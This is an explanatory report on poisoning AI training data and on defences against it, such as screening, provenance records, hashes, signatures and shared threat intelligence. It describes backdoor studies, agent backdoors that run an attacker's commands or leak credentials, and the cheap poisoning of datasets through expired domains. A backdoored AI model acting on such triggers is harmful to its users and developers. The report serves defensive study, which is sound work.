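# Data validation and shared threat intelligence as defences against training-data poisoning

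## What are training-data poisoning, data validation and shared threat intelligence?

Training-data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering examples in a training set so that a model trained on them misbehaves. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that was learning to recognise computer worms. The problem has grown because developers now train on text and images from millions of strangers, too much for people to review first.

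Data validation means all the checks that a developer makes on data before training. It includes screening, which means examining the examples and removing suspect ones, and provenance checks, which trace where the data came from, who handled it and how it changed. Shared threat intelligence is evidence about attackers and their methods that organisations pass to one another, so that an attack on one can serve as a warning to the rest.

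### From web page to finished model

A modern AI model learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so anyone who can change the examples has some influence over what the model learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of connections in a layered network, whenever the model makes mistakes. Each layer turns an input into a more abstract description. The model encodes each example internally as a list of numbers, called a representation. Examples that the model treats as alike tend to have similar representations, and several screening methods depend on this.

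Few developers publish enough detail for an outsider to follow a dataset from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released family of language models, is an exception. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut the collection to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies cut it to about 9.7 billion.

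A small classifier then gave each page a quality score, and the developers sampled pages by topic and score. In one example of their sampling rule, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. They also added academic papers, code, mathematical web pages and Wikipedia. The resulting mix had 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

All this filtering is meant to improve data quality and efficiency. It may well remove some poisoned pages along with the low-quality ones, but a fluent poisoned page on a respectable site would probably pass, and a high quality score could even result in several copies of it in the training data.

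Pretraining, the first and largest stage, runs on this mix and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. The Olmo developers followed it with a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of their best material, plus problems in mathematics and coding. Then came fine-tuning, which shapes the model's behaviour with much smaller datasets: example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems on which the model is rewarded for good responses. Other AI models wrote part of this material. One bad example makes up a far larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a pretraining corpus.

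A developer who discovers poisoned data only after training may have to repeat some of the work, which is expensive. Training and evaluating the largest original Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

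### Where an attacker could stand

Developers obtain training data by several routes, each of which gives different people a way to influence the data. *What Carries Forward* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, lists the main ones: downloading public datasets, crawling the web, reusing data from their own products, licensing collections from other companies, paying people to write or label examples, and generating examples with models.

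An outsider can poison training data without access to the developer. Anyone can publish a page that a crawler may collect, or edit a site that accepts public contributions. Some do so openly. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. Outsiders who use a developer's product can also influence later stages of training if the developer trains on their conversations or ratings.

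Suppliers can pass on poison knowingly or unknowingly. They include dataset publishers, labelling contractors, companies that sell licensed text and suppliers of partly trained models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft security researchers, treats both poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to hijack coding agents, including by making them run an attacker's commands. Data validation may not detect a poisoned checkpoint. If the supplier tampered with the weights directly, which NIST calls model poisoning, a buyer could inspect every example in its own dataset and find nothing wrong.

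An insider is an employee or contractor who can change the data once the developer holds it. An intruder who steals an insider's password can do much the same. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies in the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to guard against both from the moment they take data in. An insider can alter a file after the screening team has approved it. Checking the examples again might miss the change, but comparing the file with a reliable record of the approved version would reveal it.

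### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning. One early example it gives is a 2008 attack on spam filters. Researchers put long runs of ordinary words into training messages labelled as spam, and the filter then began to block legitimate mail. This damage is usually easy to notice because the model's scores on standard tests fall.

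Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers to a few inputs the attacker has chosen, such as one person's photograph or questions about one company. The model handles other inputs as before, so a developer who doesn't test the chosen ones has little reason to suspect anything.

The third aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choice. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class. Others later did the same to face recognition systems, using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and the hidden behaviour can be answering requests that the model would normally refuse. Li, Zhao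 and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that backdoors leave accuracy intact on inputs without the trigger, so good test scores are almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

A backdoor requires more of the attacker, who has to influence the training data and also get the trigger into the finished model's input. The second step is easy with a public chatbot, since anyone can type a phrase. The boundary between targeted poisoning and backdoors is less clear for language models than for image classifiers. In one example, a model gives bad summaries whenever a query contains a certain phrase. NIST classifies this as targeted poisoning, but most researchers would call it a backdoor.

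### Wrong labels and right ones

Many training examples consist of an input and a label that gives the correct answer. The crudest poisoned examples have the wrong label, such as a picture of a dog marked "cat" or a fraudulent payment marked "legitimate". A careful person who checked the example would see the mistake.

Clean-label poison would survive that check because the attacker leaves the label correct and changes the input instead, often so slightly that a person sees nothing odd. One method alters an image so that its representation is close to that of the target, a different image. The model then learns to give both images the same answer. NIST considers clean-label poisoning the more realistic threat in many settings, because attackers often can't choose the labels. For instance, the makers of a malicious program can submit files to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus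 tools label them. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that use false labels.

Pretraining text has no separate labels, because the model learns to predict the next token and the text itself supplies the answers. A similar distinction still applies, though. A reader who knows the subject can spot a false statement or a harmful reply, so human review helps somewhat against these. The same reader would not spot an unremarkable sentence with an odd phrase in it, so developers have to look for patterns across many examples or in the model's representations of them.

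### Poisoning is not prompt injection

Poisoning attacks a model during training, whereas prompt injection attacks a model already in use by placing instructions in the material it reads. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST points out, so a model asked to summarise a web page may follow a command hidden in the page.

The same page could serve either attack. It may become poison if a crawler collects it for a training set, or an injection if a chatbot opens it while answering a question. The injection ends once the chatbot no longer reads the page, but a poisoned model retains what it learned in every later conversation until somebody repairs or replaces it.

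Surveys differ on which attacks they group with poisoning. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) put it in the same family as jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around a finished model's safety rules, on the grounds that data corrupts the model in both cases. That classification is reasonable, but screening a training set doesn't catch jailbreaks, because they arrive after training.

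### How to score a screen

A screen makes two kinds of mistake. It misses poison, and it flags clean examples. Suppose a developer screens 100,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the screen catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Precision is low despite the high recall and low false-positive rate because poison is rare, so even a small error rate on the clean examples produces more false alarms than there are poisoned examples.

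The effect is extreme at the scale of the web. If 250 of the 9.7 billion pages in the Olmo collection were poisoned, the screen, with the same error rates, would catch 225 of them but also flag 97 million clean pages. Only about one in every 431,000 flagged pages would be poisoned. The figure of 250 is realistic, since fewer than 300 files can mislead a language model, according to *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026).

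No team could read that many flagged pages, but it could discard them all, which may be a good solution for pretraining. The Olmo developers had already discarded more than 200 billion pages for other reasons, and losing another 1% would hardly matter unless the false alarms were mostly in one subject or writing style that the model needs. False alarms do more harm in fine-tuning data, which is harder to replace, especially when experts wrote it by hand.

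### What others have seen

The idea of shared threat intelligence comes from network security. In its *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2016), NIST defines indicators as technical traces which suggest that an attack is coming, is under way or has succeeded. An indicator might be a web domain, the subject line of a malicious email, or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Threat intelligence is a broader term for evidence about attackers, their methods and their traces that someone has collected and analysed so that defenders can act on it.

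NIST describes the benefit of sharing as "one organization's detection" becoming "another's prevention". In one of the guide's scenarios, criminals get a conference's attendee list and send fraudulent emails to attendees who work in corporate accounting, hoping to break into their machines and transfer money abroad. One company spots the emails and notices that every recipient went to the conference six months earlier. It contacts the organisers and other firms that attended, and they exchange the email headers, attachments and links. The other firms then search their own mail and network records for these and find machines that the criminals may have reached. In another scenario, a large retailer suffers a breach and doesn't share the method, which then works on several of its competitors over the following weeks.

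Useful indicators of poisoning might be the domain that served the bad pages, the account that uploaded a dataset, the hash of a poisoned file or the trigger phrase. Organisations can exchange them by email or in standard formats that software reads automatically.

Data validation relies on what one developer can see in its own data, such as odd labels, unusual text or clusters of strange representations, while shared threat intelligence relies on what others have found. Validation needs no warning, so it may catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But 250 ordinary-looking pages among 9.7 billion may not stand out by any measure the developer thinks to apply. If another laboratory has already found the trigger phrase in its own model and shares it, the developer can search its data for that phrase, which takes little effort and produces few false alarms when the phrase is unusual. Sharing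 doesn't help the first organisation attacked, and it helps later ones little if the attacker uses a new site and a new trigger each time.

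## How much poisoned data does an attack need, and has it happened in practice?

For years, researchers measured poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data can plant specific behaviours in a language model. For the simplest behaviour, producing gibberish, 0.001% was enough. An attacker would need 5.9 billion tokens, or several million web pages, to control 0.1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the Olmo mix. If an attack's success depends on the percentage, large models are fairly safe, because few attackers could publish that much text and get it all collected.

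In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence against this assumption, at least for simple backdoors.

### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use a fixed computing budget well, so the smallest trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount for their size, to test whether extra clean data would protect a model of the same size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data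 at random positions and ran every combination three times.

The planted behaviour was harmless, since the model was only meant to write gibberish after seeing the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning. They gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and is low for fluent prose and high for random tokens. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

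The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035%, about 20 times as much, for the 600-million-parameter model. Yet in Anthropic's charts, the smaller model was the slowest of the four to learn the backdoor from 250 documents and showed the weakest effect. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly overlap.

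Souly and colleagues then tested another behaviour, switching from English to German, on an open model with 6.9 billion parameters that was halfway through pretraining. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

The researchers acknowledge several limits to their study. Both behaviours are simple, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. They put the poison directly into the training set, so they did not have to get a crawler to collect it. They did not check whether the backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning, and they note that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes only that poisoning "may be easier than previously believed".

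### What a fixed count means for the defender

Because an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, a developer can't defend against it just by collecting more clean data to dilute the poison. Doubling the crawl also gives the attacker more places to publish.

Partial screening is also less useful when an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. Suppose an attacker gets 2,500 of them into the raw data. A screen must catch more than 90% to leave fewer than 250, and 96% to leave 100, the number with which attacks failed in the tests. If the attacker gets 25,000 in, the screen must catch 99.6% to leave 100.

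However, getting 250 documents into a training set takes far more than 250 attempts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text posted in public comment sections would reach a model. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation on stored copies of pages, 72% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters used for Olmo 3. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents included. Spammers already automate commenting on this scale. An attacker who can change pages after a dataset's publishers have listed them would need far fewer attempts.

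The fixed count applies to backdoors, and does not carry over to attacks that aim to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on clean and partly corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the corrupted share of the training tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective depended smoothly on ε, a would generally be 2, so doubling that share would quadruple the damage. The exponents they measured are not whole numbers and vary with model size and training time. The damage still shrinks towards zero as the share does, so 250 corrupted pages among billions would do no noticeable harm of this kind.

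A likely reason for the difference is that almost every clean page trains the model to write normally, which counteracts general corruption. Hardly any clean page contains a rare trigger, so clean text does little to undo the model's learned response to that trigger.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

The largest open question in the 2025 study was whether 250 documents would also be enough for a behaviour that could do real damage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text poisoned to make them run a command of the attacker's choosing, then fine-tuned them on clean data. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the model produced the command in at least one of 32 tries.

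These are the results for single training runs in which the trigger was a rare string of characters:

| Parameters | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
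| 4 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The attack was much stronger when the trigger was instead a piece of ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data gave an average success rate of 92.7% in the 4-billion-parameter model, but 250 poisoned documents still gave 0% at all three model sizes.

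So 250 documents is not a universal threshold. It is hard to tell whether count or percentage matters more here because single runs vary a lot. At 0.1%, three runs of the largest model with the rare trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20%. Document counts are also a poor unit for comparing studies. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while those of Hu and colleagues averaged about 200, judging by the shares they report, so 2,500 of the short documents contain roughly as much text as 250 of the long ones. Anthropic also points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into a dataset could make that page longer.

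The evidence on whether fine-tuning removes poison is mixed. In the agent experiments, the backdoor survived fine-tuning, and the attack succeeded more often in larger models. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite when they tried a subtler attack that made models prefer one company to its rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of tokens moved the preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining but only 2.6 points after fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Neither group tested models with more than 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear which pattern holds for the models most people use.

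### Count or percentage in fine-tuning?

Most of the evidence from fine-tuning also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for poison that makes a model leak its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the model reproduced 6% to 7.5% of the data almost word for word, whether the fine-tuning set had 2,500 examples or 10,000.

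But the number needed can be much higher than 100. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 experiments on a backdoor that makes an agent send a user's credentials to an attacker. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The percentage affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When they did, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. A developer would fairly easily find a backdoor that exceeded it.

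In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the percentage of poisoned data decided whether their attack worked at all. The poisoned answers give a model a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion without ever mentioning it. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as a set twice the size with the same 40% share of poison. The attack had no trigger, which may explain why this result conflicts with the others. Without a trigger to set the poisoned examples apart, each clean example can pull the model directly back towards normal behaviour.

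Adding clean data can make a poisoning attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael, which served as the trigger. The resulting model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists without the name to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and vanished when all of them were.

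The paper's explanation is that if every example contains the trigger, the model can't learn whether the behaviour belongs to the trigger or to the task. It also needs clean examples of the same task. An attack still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, so there is still reason to count them. But the result makes one natural precaution less reliable, which is to train a small test model on a suspect batch of data and check whether it misbehaves. The batch could look harmless alone and still create a backdoor once the developer mixes it with the rest of the training data.

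### Confirmed cases

All the results so far come from researchers who poisoned their own models. Attacks on systems in real use are much harder to document, and the clearest cases involve older technology than today's language models.

One case of poisoning in practice is recorded in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one family of ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment). They found that somebody had used a tool to generate many variants of one file and uploaded them to a service where security companies share malware samples. Many of the variants did not run, but several companies' products began to label them as that ransomware. The evidence is good because others could inspect the samples. Nobody has publicly identified the person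 responsible or the motive.

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist messages. Microsoft confirmed that a group of users had mounted a coordinated attack. It is uncertain how much Tay learned from them, because Microsoft did not explain the details and some of the worst messages came from users telling Tay to repeat their words.

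### Attempts with unknown effect

Email providers train spam filters partly on users' reports, so spammers can try to corrupt the training data with false reports. Google security researcher Elie Bursztein wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts in a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. Google could see the attempts in its own records, but outsiders cannot judge how far they succeeded.

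The Pravda network, the most discussed recent example, consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in early 2025 that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The group suggested that the sites may be meant for AI crawlers, since they are awkward to use and seem to have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests.

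This is weak evidence of poisoning. Several of the chatbots cited the network's articles, which suggests they found the articles by searching the web while answering. A later audit of four chatbots, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found false claims in only 5% of answers. The researchers thought most references to the network occurred because reliable sources on obscure topics were scarce. Neither test examined training data. The closest laboratory parallel is the company-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues, in which fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models.

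Activists, by contrast, announce what they are doing. The Poison Fountain campaign is one example. Another is Nightshade, a free tool that University of Chicago researchers released in January 2024. It alters artists' images so that image generators trained on them without permission learn wrong associations. It worked on models that its creators trained themselves, but it is not known whether it has damaged a commercial model. Download figures don't show how many altered images a developer collected or kept.

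### Why the public record is thin

A developer may never discover a backdoor in its own model. If it does, it has commercial and legal reasons not to disclose it, and outsiders can rarely check without the training data. The small number of confirmed cases could therefore mean that poisoning is rare or that it mostly goes unnoticed.

Even with open data, a suspicious page is weak evidence that someone poisoned a model. The page may be spam or a joke, or the developer's filters may have removed it before training. The most direct way to show that it changed a model is to train a second model without it and compare the two, but few people can afford this for a large model.

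## How can developers check where data came from and whether it has changed?

Without judging a file's contents, developers can check who supplied it, what happened to it on the way, and whether anyone has changed it since a trusted person approved it. These checks work equally well on text, images and sound, and an attacker can't get past them by making the poison more subtle. But they depend on an earlier record that the developer can trust.

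### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If a file's hash matches the one recorded earlier, the developer can therefore be confident that the file has not changed.

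Developers can combine the hashes of a large dataset in a structure called a Merkle tree. They hash each example, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any example changes the root, so developers can check the whole dataset with that one hash. They can also prove that a particular document belongs to the dataset. As *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, the prover supplies only the document's hash and the neighbouring hashes along its path to the root. For the 9.7 billion pages in the Olmo collection, that would mean 34 neighbouring hashes, or about one kilobyte.

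A matching hash doesn't show who made a file or whether it is harmless. Files can also have different hashes when their content is the same in every way that matters. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found that 15.6% of the images in a dataset made from Android apps were duplicates, even though no file hash occurred twice. This happens because apps with the same code can differ in their packaging. In text, tiny changes in wording produce a different hash even when the meaning is identical, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out. A developer who deletes a poisoned document by its hash may therefore leave slightly altered copies behind.

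The recorded hash also has to come from somewhere safe. If it is stored on the same server as the file, an intruder can replace both.

### Signatures and append-only logs

A digital signature protects against that kind of replacement. The signer uses a private key, a secret number, to turn the file's hash into a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, so a valid one shows that somebody with the key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show that the signer examined the data or was honest, and an intruder who steals the key can sign any file.

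People who check a signature also need to know whose key it is. *Sentry* (2025), which presents a system for authenticating datasets and models, describes how the signing service Sigstore handles this. Signers prove their identity by logging in, and Sigstore records their identities and signatures in a public log.

An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or remove them. In one common design, each new entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry would change every later hash. The operator could still secretly rewrite the whole log, so outsiders need to keep copies of recent hashes and compare them. This lets them show that an entry existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but not that it was true when it was added.

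*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a training pipeline for sound recordings that combines hashes, signatures and logs. After preparing the data, the developer hashes each example's identifier, label and files, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and signs the root. The developer can also publish the root in an append-only log. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result differs from the signed root, so changing even one label would halt the run. However, this check would not catch poison that arrived before the developer built the tree, because it would be part of the signed version.

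### Versions and lineage records

People often change datasets for good reasons, such as to correct labels, remove private information or crop images. Dataset versioning means keeping each state of a dataset under its own identifier, with a note of what changed. A developer can then find out which version a model was trained on, compare it with another version to find every difference, and restore an earlier one. Restoring an earlier version only helps if the developer knows roughly when the poisoned data was added, and the version history alone doesn't show that.

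A lineage record shows who supplied the data, how it was processed and which models trained on it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that writes part of this record automatically. Engineers submit a model, a dataset and training settings to a platform, which runs the training, hashes the files involved and signs the resulting list, called a bill of materials. Anyone who later receives the dataset or the model can check whether it has changed by comparing its hash with the one on the list.

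The platform can only record what happens after the data reaches it. For everything before that, the developer depends on earlier handlers' notes, which are often poor. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits datasets, found missing or ambiguous information about licences and authorship in many widely used collections, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

Someone who buys a finished model also faces the risk that the seller could list a clean dataset and train on a different one. One proposed remedy, proof-of-learning, requires the trainer to save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. A checker then repeats some of the training steps and compares the results with the saved copies. But *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers found ways to forge these records with less computation than honest training requires.

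### Web pages that change hands

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of image files. LAION-5B, for example, lists more than five billion addresses with captions. Copies of the images would take up several hundred terabytes, and publishing them could raise copyright and privacy problems. Developers who train on the dataset download the images from the listed addresses, perhaps years later, and the images may no longer be the ones the maintainers saw.

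Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone else can buy it and put a different image at the old address. The caption stays the same because it is part of the list. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether it was for sale.

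For less than $60 a year at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The paper puts the share available for $1,000 at between 0.02% and 0.79%, although its detailed table has slightly lower figures. These are some of them, with the last two columns giving minimum values:

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
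|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones aren't safe either. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have gained control of 0.1% of its images by buying expired domains for $1,000. Some of the domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect the images.

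Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains from each and logging the requests. They answered every request with an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a model, using their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a second test, 1,000 replacements made an image generator's safety filter treat a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. In both tests they replaced only images whose domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total.

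The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. They had the original images for CC-3M, so they looked there for domains that hosted more than ten images, had changed owner and had started serving different pictures. The only one they found belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements. Their search of LAION-400M was less thorough because nobody had kept the original files.

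### What hash checks caught and what they cost

Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple defence in which the maintainer hashes each image when adding it to the list and publishes the hash next to the address. The downloader then hashes each image it receives and discards any that doesn't match the published hash. This prevents a new owner of the domain from substituting a different image.

Hashes reveal changes to a dataset only if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the older datasets, came with hashes, but when the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset could verify the hashes.

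Harmless changes also alter an image's hash, since a website may compress its pictures again, resize them or upload sharper versions. Of the 3.3 million images that CC-3M listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. A check that required identical hashes would have thrown away 62% of the images still online, though almost certainly very few of them were poisoned. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image whose hash matches the original's.

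After the researchers contacted them, maintainers began publishing image hashes for six of the ten datasets: CC-3M, its larger successor CC-12M, and four from LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. However, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

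Hashes give weaker protection when a maintainer adds them after collecting the data. LAION-5B uses web data collected up to September 2022, but LAION (2024) reports that it computed the hashes in early 2023. If a domain changed owners in between, LAION would have hashed the new owner's image and treated it as the original. This gap matters because web content changes quickly. Carlini and colleagues found that 175 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed at least slightly between the dataset's release in November 2021 and their own download in April 2022.

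The type of hash may also be a weakness. Carlini and colleagues recommended SHA-256, whereas LAION mentions MD5 and SHA-1, older functions for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. An attacker who supplied the original image could prepare such a pair in advance, but replacing somebody else's image with one that has the same hash would still be impractical.

LAION later also used its hashes to remove links to suspected child abuse images from LAION-5B. It had withdrawn the dataset in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found such links. Two child-protection organisations gave LAION more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and links. LAION compared these and a further list from Stanford with its own hashes, and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open the images. It released the cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. People with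 older copies can compare the two versions and delete what LAION removed.

Lists of web addresses remain important. LAION's method uses them, and Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, name it as one of three dominant ways to build image datasets with billions of examples.

### The May 2025 government guidance

In May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners including the US National Security Agency and the FBI turned much of this into official advice. The advice is not binding and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their own operations.

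The agencies advise organisations to sign each dataset on arrival and keep it in a signed, append-only database. Anyone who changes the data should sign the change. A permanent edit, such as cropping an image, should become a new entry instead of replacing the old one. The organisation should verify the database's certificate for every training run that uses the data and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database. The agencies accept that organisations may sometimes need to delete old material, which a strictly append-only database would not allow.

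For lists of web addresses, the guidance adopts the hash check that Carlini and colleagues proposed. It also recommends that maintainers periodically download the material again and remove or flag anything that has changed. It recommends using snapshots of publicly editable sites only if a trusted party has verified them.

Raw web crawls are harder to check because there is no approved original to compare them with. The agencies suggest looking for agreement between sources, for instance by accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would make an attack harder, but it would also exclude much rare material. Spammers also already post the same text on thousands of sites. The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it for now.

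They also want buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify a dataset that contains undiscovered poisoned data.

The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" it. The 250-document study, published five months later, casts doubt on this advice for simple backdoors.

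### What EU law requires

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. "Where appropriate", this includes measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data. The duty also covers tampering with pre-trained components, which matters to companies that build on somebody else's model. The article doesn't specify hashes, signatures or any other method.

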